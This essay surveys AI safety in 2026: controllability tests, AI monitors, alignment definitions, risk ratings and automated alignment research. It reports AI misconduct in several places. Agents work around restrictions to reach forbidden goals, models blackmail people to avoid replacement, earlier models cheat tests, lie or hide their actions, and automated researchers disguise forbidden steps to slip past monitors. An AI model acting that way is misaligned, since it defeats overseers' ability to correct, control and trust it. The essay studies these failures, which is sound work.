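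By contrast, Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *Position: AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* that alignment is necessary but not sufficient. They call a system controllable if people can reliably interrupt, overrule, redirect and restrict it while it is running, without making it less useful when nobody intervenes. To measure this, they wrote 900 risky tasks for AI agents. Each task included a safety condition and a forbidden goal, and the agent failed if it kept pursuing that goal.

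An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed 63% of the time. Two kinds of added safeguard reduced the failure rate only to 58% and 59%. In tasks that involved gathering information about internal systems, the agent failed at least 90% of the time with or without the safeguards. It often acknowledged a restriction and then looked for another way to pursue the same goal.

These percentages don't show how often agents disobey in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues built the tasks with methods for tricking models and selected tasks in which the goal conflicted with the safety condition. They also tested add-on skills rather than a separate mechanism that could stop an agent regardless of what it decided to do. GPT-5.2 was no longer among the most capable models by late 2026.

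If alignment means trying to do what developers intend, an agent that understands a legitimate order to stop but carries on is not fully aligned. The test results therefore don't show that an aligned agent would be uncontrollable. A better reason to treat controllability as a separate requirement is that even a well-meaning agent might misunderstand an order or receive two conflicting ones, and its developer would need a reliable way to overrule it. Li and colleagues propose routing an agent's actions through a separate layer that enforces restrictions and keeps records, although they don't claim to have a complete design.

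This argument is strongest for systems that can't disable their own brakes. A superintelligence might be able to, and if so, the brakes would work only as long as it chose to leave them alone. Developers would then need an aligned system as well as the brakes, which would protect them from the system's mistakes but not from its hostility.

### What very fast progress would leave

Defences that are already in place would last longest. An offline backup or a fix to widely used software remains useful however quickly the next model arrives, although a more capable attacker may find a way around it. Korman's plan to learn from failures is much more vulnerable to rapid AI progress, because people need time to investigate an incident and change what they are doing before the next one. Schneier's systems of rules would have the same problem because they move slowly.

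AI monitors could keep up with the agents' speed, but trusted monitors might fall behind in capability. Suppose a developer needs a year with a model before trusting it as a monitor. The best trusted monitor would then be two generations behind the newest system if a new generation arrives every six months, and four behind if one arrives every three months. Monitoring would keep working under very fast progress only if developers could also establish trust faster, or if serious misconduct stayed easy to recognise.

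Confining agents and limiting their access would still work for weaker systems, which might continue to do most of the world's routine tasks. Meanwhile, companies would face growing pressure to give the most capable systems more freedom. Common rules could counter that pressure, but governments would have to agree on them and enforce them while the systems were changing.

Christiano thinks rapid AI-driven research would probably produce systems that people could no longer control. He adds, in an interview discussed in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that existing risk assessments might not detect this in time. Even if a company did notice and delayed using its model, the model might leak or be stolen, because security at the leading companies is too weak.

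None of the other safeguards therefore seems able to replace alignment for the most capable systems if progress is very fast. They could still reduce the number of systems that have to be aligned and the damage that the others do. They would be more useful if the capability gap stayed small, and some developers now want to limit it. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on these limits and to have safeguards ready before each increase in capability.

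## What alignment would have to achieve, and how far it has come

Imperfect alignment is good enough while other safeguards catch the failures. If a coding agent cheats on one task in a hundred, a company that tests its code will find most of the cheating and can retrain the agent. If alignment were the main safeguard, the agent would have to be far more reliable, because people might not notice a failure, or might notice it too late to repair it.

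### When alignment would have to hold

No developer can train a system on every situation it will meet, so a system that behaved well in training may still fail in a new situation. In an essay on whether AI minds will be too alien to be safe, Carlsmith says a system must behave safely on every dangerous input it actually receives, meaning any input that gives it a chance to go rogue, but needn't behave well on every input that anyone could invent. He compares this to software that sorts photographs. Someone can alter a picture so that the software makes a mistake no person would make, but the software may still be reliable enough for ordinary use.

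A developer can correct photo-sorting software after it makes mistakes, but may not get that chance with a very capable AI. Carlsmith accepts that safe behaviour would have to carry over to new situations on the first try that matters for safety. He also accepts that strange motives make this harder, because people can't easily predict how such motives will apply in a new case.

The most important new situation is one in which the system could succeed at causing serious harm. Carlsmith divides an AI's incentives into four parts, which also fit a bank clerk who has a chance to embezzle. The clerk may be content with the salary (which Carlsmith calls satisfaction), dislike lying to colleagues (inhibition), fear prison (failure aversion), or have little wish to be rich (low ambition). Any of these can keep the clerk honest, and the clerk's behaviour looks the same whichever it is. But fear of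 prison works only while the bank has auditors. Likewise, an AI that behaves well because it expects a monitor to catch it may stop once the monitor can't. As control weakens, good behaviour has to come increasingly from satisfaction, inhibition and low ambition.

Alignment would also have to persist each time AI systems build their successors. An aligned system could still build a misaligned successor by mistake. It would have to try to make its successor aligned, and either know how to do that or recognise that it doesn't and tell people.

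### Carlsmith's definition of solving the problem

In an earlier essay, Carlsmith sets four conditions for solving the alignment problem:

- **Safety:** people avoid a "loss of control", in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans end up sidelined or dead.
- **Benefits:** somebody gains access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as cures for diseases, whether or not they choose to use it that way.
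- **Creation:** somebody builds superintelligent AI agents.
- **Elicitation:** people can safely get those agents to do their best at the main tasks they are useful for.

Carlsmith defines a rogue AI as one that seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown or lying about its abilities. By this definition, a dictator has not lost control of an AI general that invades a neighbouring country on his orders. People who voluntarily hand power to AI systems have not lost control either, though Carlsmith notes that this could still turn out badly and would make later rogue behaviour easier.

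He treats the pursuit of Benefits as the main threat to Safety. People could avoid the problem by not building superintelligent agents, and perhaps still get many of the benefits from narrower AI systems or enhanced human minds. They could also "handle" it by building such agents but using them only for a few safe purposes, such as mathematics. He thinks people should accept losing some benefits if necessary.

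The benefit he cares about most is safe, superintelligent help with the transition to advanced AI, including help making the next generation of systems safe. His definition therefore assumes that some of these systems would choose to keep their successors safe, or to warn people that they can't.

Carlsmith's definition doesn't specify why the agents behave safely, so restrictions on what they can do may contribute as well as their motives. Anyone who expects control to fail therefore needs more from motives than the definition requires. In other respects the definition is deliberately modest, and Carlsmith names five stricter standards that he doesn't adopt.

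| Stricter standard | What it requires | Why Carlsmith leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at all scales | People can safely go on to build the most capable AI that is possible at all | The first superintelligences could help with this, or warn that it isn't safe |
| Fully competitive safety | Safety costs so little that careful developers can keep up with extremely reckless ones | It only has to be cheap enough for the competition that really exists |
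| Permanent safety | Nobody ever loses control to AI in future | He thinks this tries to control the future too much |
| Near-term safety | Nobody loses control in, say, the first few decades after superintelligence | He wants to concentrate on the technical problem, and some ways of stabilising the world are frightening themselves |
| Complete alignment | The AI fully shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection | He doubts that the main benefits depend on it |

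Carlsmith's definition of solving the problem leaves out near-term safety, which matters a lot to the argument that safety will rest on alignment. One company could meet all four of his conditions while another company's rogue AI was already loose and about to take over. He acknowledges that solving the problem in his sense is "very much not enough" to prevent this. For alignment to keep the world safe, either every developer of very capable AI would have to achieve it, or the aligned systems would have to be strong enough to protect people from the rest.

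Complete alignment is more controversial. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Carlsmith reviews in his essay on alien minds, expect training to produce motives that are at least slightly wrong. They think a superintelligence would pursue its goals so hard that even a small error would leave the world with almost nothing people value. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen with a system that has long-term goals of its own and pursues them without limit, but he doesn't think anyone should build one. He would rather build systems that follow instructions and refuse opportunities to seize power. Such systems can have more error in their motives and still be safe, as long as they never take those opportunities.

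Carlsmith concedes that a system with any long-term goals might look for the nearest strategy its scruples don't forbid, much as a company hires lawyers to find a legal way round a tax. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that refusal would hold, but calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down power. If people had to rely on it for a while, he would want them to move quickly to something better. (He was about to start a job at Anthropic when he wrote this, and says the views are his own.)

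### How long a property survives inheritance

Suppose each generation of AI systems builds the next and passes on a property such as honesty with probability p. If each transfer is independent of the others, the property survives n generations with probability pⁿ.

| Chance of passing it on (p) | After 5 generations | After 10 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
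| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

If a method has a 95% chance of preserving the property in each new generation, the property would more likely than not be lost within 20 generations, or five years at one generation every three months. Even with a 99% chance, it would be lost almost one time in five over the same period.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent, which they probably wouldn't be. Developers are likely to use similar methods and tests each time, so a method that worked once may well keep working. In the extreme case, there is a 95% chance that the method always works and a 5% chance that it never does. The property would then survive 20 generations with probability 0.95 instead of 0.36.

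With shared methods, however, an error that gets past the checks once may get past them every time. A reader commenting on Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) argues that human scientists correct one another partly because different groups make different mistakes. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, the same subtle error could appear throughout it and go unnoticed.

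The calculation also assumes that nobody can repair a lost property. If people caught and repaired nine out of ten losses before the next generation, a 95% method would in effect become a 99.5% one, and the property would survive 20 generations about 90% of the time. This is a large gain from a modest amount of control, but it disappears if people can no longer check or stop the systems.

The risk of losing alignment might also change from one generation to the next. If aligned systems got better at aligning their successors, the risk might start at 5% and halve each time. Alignment would then have about a 90% chance of surviving however many generations followed. But if the task got harder faster than the systems got better at it, the risk might start at 1% and double each time, and the chance of survival would fall below half after only six generations. Nobody has measured which case is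 closer to the truth, so the example isn't a forecast of how long alignment would last, but it shows why a standard that seems high for a single model may be too low for a long series.

### Whether relying on alignment means handing over decisions

If people rely on aligned AI that they can't check, it is unclear in what sense they are still in charge. This became a public dispute in November 2026. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of an Axios report, cites unnamed sources who said many people at Anthropic believed humanity should one day surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios had also described an old Anthropic slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

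Dario Amodei called the accusation absurd in the statement mentioned earlier, where he rejects government by AI but is more open to AI doing particular jobs. In the passages that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei also has reservations about some of those jobs. He thinks developers may need to limit AI that builds its own successors, and should be careful with AI that does alignment research, since they may not be able to trust its work.

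The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* contrasts this denial with two of Amodei's earlier remarks. In February, he said that people would want to leave matters to AI where lives or safety were at stake, and in late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be leaders who gave orders to humans. Neither remark clearly contradicts the denial, because the first may refer to particular jobs and the second is a prediction rather than a wish. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Anthropic, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public statements over the years.

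According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike of Anthropic, like Amodei, disavows what Dean Ball calls the "silent consensus", the mostly unspoken expectation that humans will stop running the world's affairs. Alexandr Wang of Meta also wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that losing all control over the future would be a terrible trade even for a cure for cancer. Amodei replied that some of his rivals repeat such slogans without doing anything different in their products.

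Mowshowitz complains that these leaders have no workable alternative to a handover, though he doesn't accuse them of secretly wanting one. They speak of democratic control, and he wonders what that would mean in practice when AI systems are far more capable than voters and officials. He thinks every proposed alternative, except not building superintelligence, is either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. He quotes a post by an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", which attributes the instability to the tendency of organisations that give more of themselves over to AI to succeed.

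Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that Amodei's appeal to democracy starts too late, because a legitimate process would first ask whether to build such AI at all, and companies have already made that decision for everyone else.

Carlsmith shows that someone can rely on alignment without wanting a handover. He hopes for a future in which people still try to understand and shape their situation, with superintelligent AIs as honest and helpful assistants. He allows that people may someday hand over much more, but his definition doesn't require them to.

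Still, human decisions would give much less protection in such a world than they do now. Patients choosing between two operations make a real choice only if the surgeon describes both honestly, and they may never find out if the surgeon lies. People who took advice from a superintelligence would be in the same position. Keeping the final decision would protect them against an honest adviser that misunderstood what they wanted, but hardly at all against a dishonest one.

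The two sides also use "handover" to mean different things. Amodei mostly means giving AI political authority. But if people let AI systems make decisions that nobody checks or could reverse, they have handed over those decisions, even if an elected government remains in office. AI that wrote a country's software, ran its laboratories and designed its own successors could determine much of that country's future without governing it. Anyone who relies on alignment because human checks have failed has accepted some practical handover, but can still reject the political kind.

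### Evidence that models are becoming better aligned

In his January 2026 essay, Leike gives the case for optimism and its limits. A year earlier, he had been worried because developers were increasingly relying on reinforcement learning and some of the resulting models behaved badly. Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on the tests meant to check its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and in one test, most of the models would blackmail people to avoid being replaced.

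Anthropic measures alignment mainly by automated auditing. One AI system puts the model in a difficult situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by harming people, and tries to make it misbehave. Another judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models from May, and Opus 4.5, from November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.5.

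Leike was especially encouraged that simple remedies had worked. Anthropic added some training examples and rewards aimed at cases like the blackmail, and such misbehaviour fell to practically zero in its tests. Some of the improvement could have come from models recognising that they were being tested, but Leike thinks this effect was small, because when Anthropic removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested, the model became both less suspicious and less misaligned.

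This is good evidence that developers can often correct faults they can see. But it comes from the company that trained the models, and it relies on AI judges that may share the models' blind spots. Leike calls the audit very imperfect. He also points out that somebody could quite easily make an equally capable but malicious version of Claude.

Boaz Barak was similarly positive in his March 2026 review, though he thought alignment was not improving fast enough to match the rising stakes. He said alignment had kept improving even after models passed the point where human supervision alone could make them safe. He had seen no very significant scheming or collusion, so developers could still use models to monitor other models. He called this perhaps the best news about AI safety so far, but warned that developers needed to keep checking for scheming and collusion. Models already had enough situational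 awareness that, if one were scheming, its alignment would be hard even to measure.

Others went further. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough and saw no point in more speculative work. He argues that models already understand human values fairly well because they learn from a vast amount of human writing. He also argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, because no new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone. He expects this because new models are very expensive, they improve rather slowly during training, and progress from one to the next has been smooth.

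David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, assuming no further progress on alignment. He had found models better aligned than he expected, and he is hopeful about using weaker but trusted AI systems to help oversee stronger ones. As Transformer notes, a one-in-twenty chance of extinction is still higher than some estimates of the combined risk from nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics.

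Garriga-Alonso's argument depends heavily on how fast AI develops. METR later found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Faster progress can still be smooth, so this doesn't refute him, but it leaves less time to learn from each failure, and he was counting on that time. Both men also reached their conclusions before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

### Anthropic's risk ratings

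During 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misalignment in its models leads to catastrophe, even as the models' scores on its alignment audit improved.

| Model | Date | Risk rating | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview | Not more capable overall than Fable 5, which Anthropic also rated very low, and no new worrying alignment properties |
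| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Low | More uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Low | No change from the overall assessment in August |

The words "but higher" go back to Mythos Preview, an earlier and very capable model. Anthropic's assessment reported that the model showed some willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions of it had, in rare cases, also tried to hide what they were doing. Anthropic didn't think this made seriously harmful actions much more likely. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) relied mostly on a comparison with Fable 5. Mowshowitz quotes the resulting rating in *Claude Opus 5*.

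Three weeks later, the company raised its general estimate from "very low" to "low", as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents, and the *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (2026) keeps the new rating.

Opus 5.5 nevertheless had the best scores of any model so far on the automated audit, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). It was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its permissions or take actions that are hard to reverse. The higher risk rating is compatible with these better scores. If an accident showed that a flight simulator left something out, an airline would have good reason to be less confident in its pilots, even if their simulator scores were better than ever.

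Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its August rating of "low risk" on a chain of claims, only some of which concern the models' aims, so the rating doesn't mean that Anthropic has shown its models to be aligned. The report also argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that monitoring and other measures would probably prevent much of the harm if they were misaligned. It considers these measures only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment were hidden and general. A much more capable model would weaken the claims about covert abilities and monitoring, and the rating would then have to rest almost entirely on the claims about the model's aims. The report lists ways this could go wrong, such as models noticing tests more often than Anthropic believes, or their behaviour changing suddenly as they grow.

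Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November models, says that such ratings ultimately come down to "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgement. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees that misalignment risk was still low. An informal judgement can be sound, but outsiders can't calculate from it how much worse the evidence would have to get before the rating changed.

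### Why some insiders remain worried

Many of the people who report progress also say that the hardest part hasn't begun. Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models produce, which lets them write training examples, find faults and check whether a fix has worked. Once they no longer understand what models are doing on many tasks, they will have to rely on scores that they can't inspect or fully trust. Leike reports that Anthropic spent much of 2025 working on better ways to supervise hard tasks without clear right answers, but made little progress.

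Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that tests the company's alignment work for weaknesses, agrees that overseeing systems smarter than humans is the crucial problem. Nobody knows yet how well current methods will work on it. In September 2026 he wrote, as The Straits Times reports, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood told Transformer that basic methods of AI-assisted oversight had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would start to fail once models became "qualitatively very superhuman". Redwood has also concluded that current alignment assessments give only weak assurance.

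OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called *An Alien Mind* on 6 September, three days after the company introduced GPT-6 Astra. Mint quotes his view that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep developing at full speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become more common until shared safety standards existed. Pachocki has access to unpublished results, and his warning doesn't obviously help OpenAI sell its new model. But he offers it as a belief, without a measurement that outsiders could check.

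Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Reuters. By 19 November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195*. The episode counts against the idea that each new model will be better aligned than the last. It also shows a company finding a fault through safety testing before release and acting on the result, neither of which could be counted on if safety depended on alignment alone.

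Stuart Russell, an AI researcher, thinks developers could make AI safe but won't without regulation. He says companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to the level people accept from nuclear reactors. Greenblatt thinks the risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with enough political will, international coordination and spending on safety. Both seem to attribute the current shortfall partly to a lack of effort. If they are right, the pace of AI development would matter as much as the difficulty of the problem.

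### What today's models can show about superintelligence

Today's models are some evidence against the gloomier predictions. A commenter on Hubinger's *alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues that earlier pessimists expected AI to pursue goals ruthlessly, but the systems developers built behave more like people. Carlsmith thinks worried researchers often treat this kind of evidence unfairly, and that if they count a model's bad behavior in an unfamiliar situation as evidence, they should count its good behavior too.

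Carlsmith drew several moderately hopeful conclusions. Models acquire human concepts such as honesty early in training, so developers can try to build motives out of them, although a model can understand honesty without caring about it. Good behaviour also carries over fairly well to situations that training didn't cover. When models misbehave, they are mostly trying to finish a task, acting out a recognisable character, or pursuing some other aim that people can understand. He hadn't yet seen an especially worrying case of a model going rogue to pursue a strange goal of its own, though he warned that this could change fast.

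Even in familiar situations, a model that passes every test may still fail many times once it is widely used. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its developer can be 95% confident that it fails fewer than about three times in 10,000 in situations of that kind. A model that did a million such tasks a day could still fail about 300 times a day. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure.

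More tests of the same kind would not answer the main question about superintelligence, which is how it would behave if it really could take over. No developer has seen a model in that position, and no responsible developer would put one there. Developers can offer a model a fake opportunity to take over, but the result is informative only if the model believes the opportunity is real. A superintelligence would presumably be better at spotting a fake than any current model, and would also have real opportunities that current models lack.

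Current successes also depend on people who can read what the models write and recognise a bad answer, so they provide little evidence about methods for supervising work that nobody understands. They are much stronger evidence about systems only slightly more capable than people, whose work researchers could still partly follow. Leike and Carlsmith both hope to use such systems for much of the research on aligning their successors.

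## How alignment research turns time into progress

Extra time helps alignment only if researchers can turn it into results, and how quickly they can do that depends on the kind of work. Ten people can write 10,000 more test questions for a developer's models about ten times faster than one person can. But hiring ten theorists won't produce a theory of how training gives a model its aims ten times sooner, because the later steps depend on ideas that nobody has had yet.

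### Work that people can share and work that has to wait

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, used invented numbers in 2022 to illustrate why adding researchers speeds up only some alignment research. In his example, aligning a very capable AI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, in which every step needs the result of the step before. The chains can run side by side, but each still takes at least 25 years, however many researchers are added.

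If such an AI is 26 years away, the researchers in this example have one year to spare. Anything that brings it two years closer makes them fail, even if it also completes all 900 years of shareable work. Soares was arguing against colleagues who defend research that makes AI more capable by saying that it helps alignment even more. They could be right about that and still do harm, if the research only saves work that others would have finished in time anyway.

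He thinks that studying how current models behave is closer to work that many people can share, and that developing theories about minds is closer to work that has to be done in sequence. One reader replied that engineering is much easier to share than mathematics, citing rapid technical progress in wartime. Another answered that engineers need a well-specified problem, and that nobody yet knows what a solution to alignment would involve, even in principle. Extra researchers can also help by trying more starting points. If a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, doubling the number of attempts may produce a best idea about twice as good, though each attempt takes just as long.

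AI systems doing research could be faster than people as well as more numerous, and speed matters a lot for work that has to be done in sequence. A system that thinks ten times as fast as a person could do 25 years of consecutive thinking in two and a half. But research also involves waiting for training runs to finish, for rare faults to appear in use, or for outside reviewers to understand a result. If a 25-year project includes five years of waiting and only the thinking speeds up, it takes 5 + 20/10 = 7 years.

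### What a fifty-fold speed-up would save

If a share *s* of a research programme can't go any faster and the rest goes *k* times as fast, the whole programme speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose 20% of a ten-year programme can't be hurried and the other 80% goes 50 times as fast. The slow part still takes two years, and the fast part shrinks from eight years to about two months. The whole programme then takes 2.2 years, which is about 4.6 times as fast as before.

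| Share that can't go faster | Speed-up if the rest goes 50 times as fast | Ten years become | Ten years become, if the rest takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 5.1 years | 5 years |
| 20% | 4.6 | 2.2 years | 2 years |
| 10% | 8.5 | 14 months | 12 months |
| 5% | 14.5 | 8 months | 6 months |
| 1% | 34 | 3.6 months | 1.2 months |

In the 20% case, even infinitely fast AI researchers would save only another two months, while halving the slow part would save a year. A developer in that position should therefore focus more on reducing the delays that keep its researchers waiting than on making AI faster. For example, it could run several long experiments at once or let outside reviewers start before the work is complete.

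The same formula applies to research that makes AI more capable. If alignment and capability research would both finish in ten years without AI help, but 20% of the alignment work and only 5% of the capability work can't be sped up, AI help would leave alignment about 18 months behind. Nobody has measured either share, but the example illustrates how the same tools could help both fields and still make the world less safe.

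### The plan to have AI do the research

Jan Leike explained one version of the plan to Daniel Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 podcast interview. Leike was then co-leading OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had given itself four years to work out how to align superintelligence. The team planned to solve only part of the problem itself. It would build an AI about as good at alignment research as a person, align that system well enough to trust its work, and have it work out how to align a better version of itself. Each version would then help align the next.

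Leike wanted AI to take over 99% or even 99.9% of the tasks in alignment research, which he thought could multiply research output by as much as a thousand. He expected the AI industry to automate the ordinary engineering anyway, such as writing code for experiments and running them. He saw his team's job as automating the other tasks, which included choosing which experiments to run and deciding what to do next.

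Filan objected that a good alignment researcher has to be clever, inventive, able to plan, and expert in how AI systems go wrong, and that an AI with those traits sounds dangerous. Anyone who could already align such an AI might have few problems left for it to solve. Leike replied that a superintelligence would have to be safe across far more kinds of work, and that people would want much stronger evidence before trusting it. He also thought an AI could do a lot of useful research in small, well-defined tasks that didn't require long-term goals.

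One reason to expect alignment to gain more from automation than capability research does is that far fewer people work on it. Suppose a company has 50 alignment researchers and 1,000 capability researchers, and each group gets 10,000 equally good AI colleagues. The capability group goes from 20 times the size of the alignment group to about 9% larger. This advantage depends on the company giving both groups the same computing power, which a company in a race has reasons not to do.

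Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* develops the plan further. His goal is an AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls it an "alignment MVP", a term he takes from Leike, after the "minimum viable product" that a start-up builds before the full version. He reasons that if people can align a superintelligence without AI help, they can also align this less demanding system. The plan might also work even if people couldn't align a superintelligence on their own. People could build such a system without handing over the research, since they could continue to check its work and intervene.

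Carlsmith thinks the plan has a real chance but could fail in several ways. People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad. A scheming AI might sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Or developers might have a suitable AI but not give the research enough time, computing power or staff. He has no clever answer to the last problem, and says developers simply have to put in the work and make the time.

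### Automated research on ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August, tested a small part of this plan. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to run "automated alignment researchers", agents that looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models:

- agreeing with a user's false belief (sycophancy);
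- complying with a harmful request in disguise (jailbreaks);
- obeying instructions hidden in data (prompt injection);
- seeking power;
- deception;
- making claims that a given source doesn't support (hallucination);
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- exploiting a flawed measure of success (reward hacking);
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one powerful chip to train the model. A separate program scored the trained model, and all five agents could see the scores and build on one another's methods.

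The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% on a test, for example, would have closed half of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score about 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that made no progress on one of the tests would score zero. They also rejected any method that clearly worsened the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

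The agents found methods that reduced each of the ten failures. The top-ranked method for each failure also beat the untrained model on an extra test that the agents had never seen, and a chosen method for each still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better in almost every automated audit. When agents could optimise for only one test instead of several different ones, their methods didn't carry over to the extra test.

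Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers for ideas on seven of the ten failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team tested in the same way. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of them, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

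Despite this result, Chen and colleagues don't call it a direct comparison. The people had to submit an idea without trying it out, while the agents learned from every attempt. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 noisy scores, so part of it was probably luck. The human participants may not have been the strongest researchers in the field. Chen and colleagues see the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, AI finds promising methods, and people refine them.

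The agents built on a good deal of earlier human work. Almost all the methods for sycophancy used the same published approach as their basis. In one comparison, removing the survey of earlier research lowered the score by nearly nine percentage points, although this was based on only one run with the survey and one without. Giving an agent a researcher's idea as a starting point made no difference, but the agents without one had read the same literature.

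A smaller experiment came closer to the plan's purpose by having Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received only some of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an audit covering the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is encouraging evidence that a model can help align a somewhat stronger one, at least for faults that people have already described and measured.

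The monitors confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but a few tried to disguise a forbidden step to get it past review. None of these attempts became a reported method. Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, so agents that tried harder might be harder to catch.

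### Automated research on open questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on the same model the central questions of two unpublished research papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and more money for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

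The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and the reviewers liked their literature surveys and some minor findings. The agents also started with hypotheses similar to the authors' own. But they tested these on small or artificial datasets, gave up the ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as important findings. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five.

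The agents could get criticism from another AI that saw only the finished paper. This AI reviewer found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and never recommended acceptance. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again with a better experiment. They had the time and money to do so, since both finished with more than half of their budget for running costs unspent.

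Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same weaknesses. Two papers are still a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own approach. Developers have also released more capable models since. The rejections are reasonable evidence that the agents of mid-2026 lacked research judgement, but little evidence of how long agents will continue to lack it.

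The two studies are compatible because they gave agents different kinds of tasks and compared the agents with very different human work. An agent working on sycophancy got a score soon after each attempt and could keep whatever raised it, but an agent studying personas had to decide for itself what would count as progress. Chen and colleagues compared their agents with people who had spent at most eight hours on an idea, while Kirgis and colleagues used questions the authors had worked on for months. The results fit Leike's two groups of tasks rather well, since AI had become good at the engineering but still struggled to decide which experiments were worth doing.

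### Solutions that are convincing but wrong

The agents in the second study produced poor work that experts easily recognised. John Wentworth is more worried about poor work that nobody recognises. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, he calls it "slop" and argues that it is a more likely route to disaster than scheming. He describes roughly this sequence:

1. A company builds an AI that can greatly speed up research, and asks it how to align a superintelligence.
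2. The AI gives an answer that looks good but is wrong. It isn't trying to deceive anyone.
3. The company's researchers don't notice, because they have little experience with the problem and can't safely build a superintelligence to test the answer.
4. The company uses the answer, lets its AI improve itself, and discovers the mistake too late or not at all.

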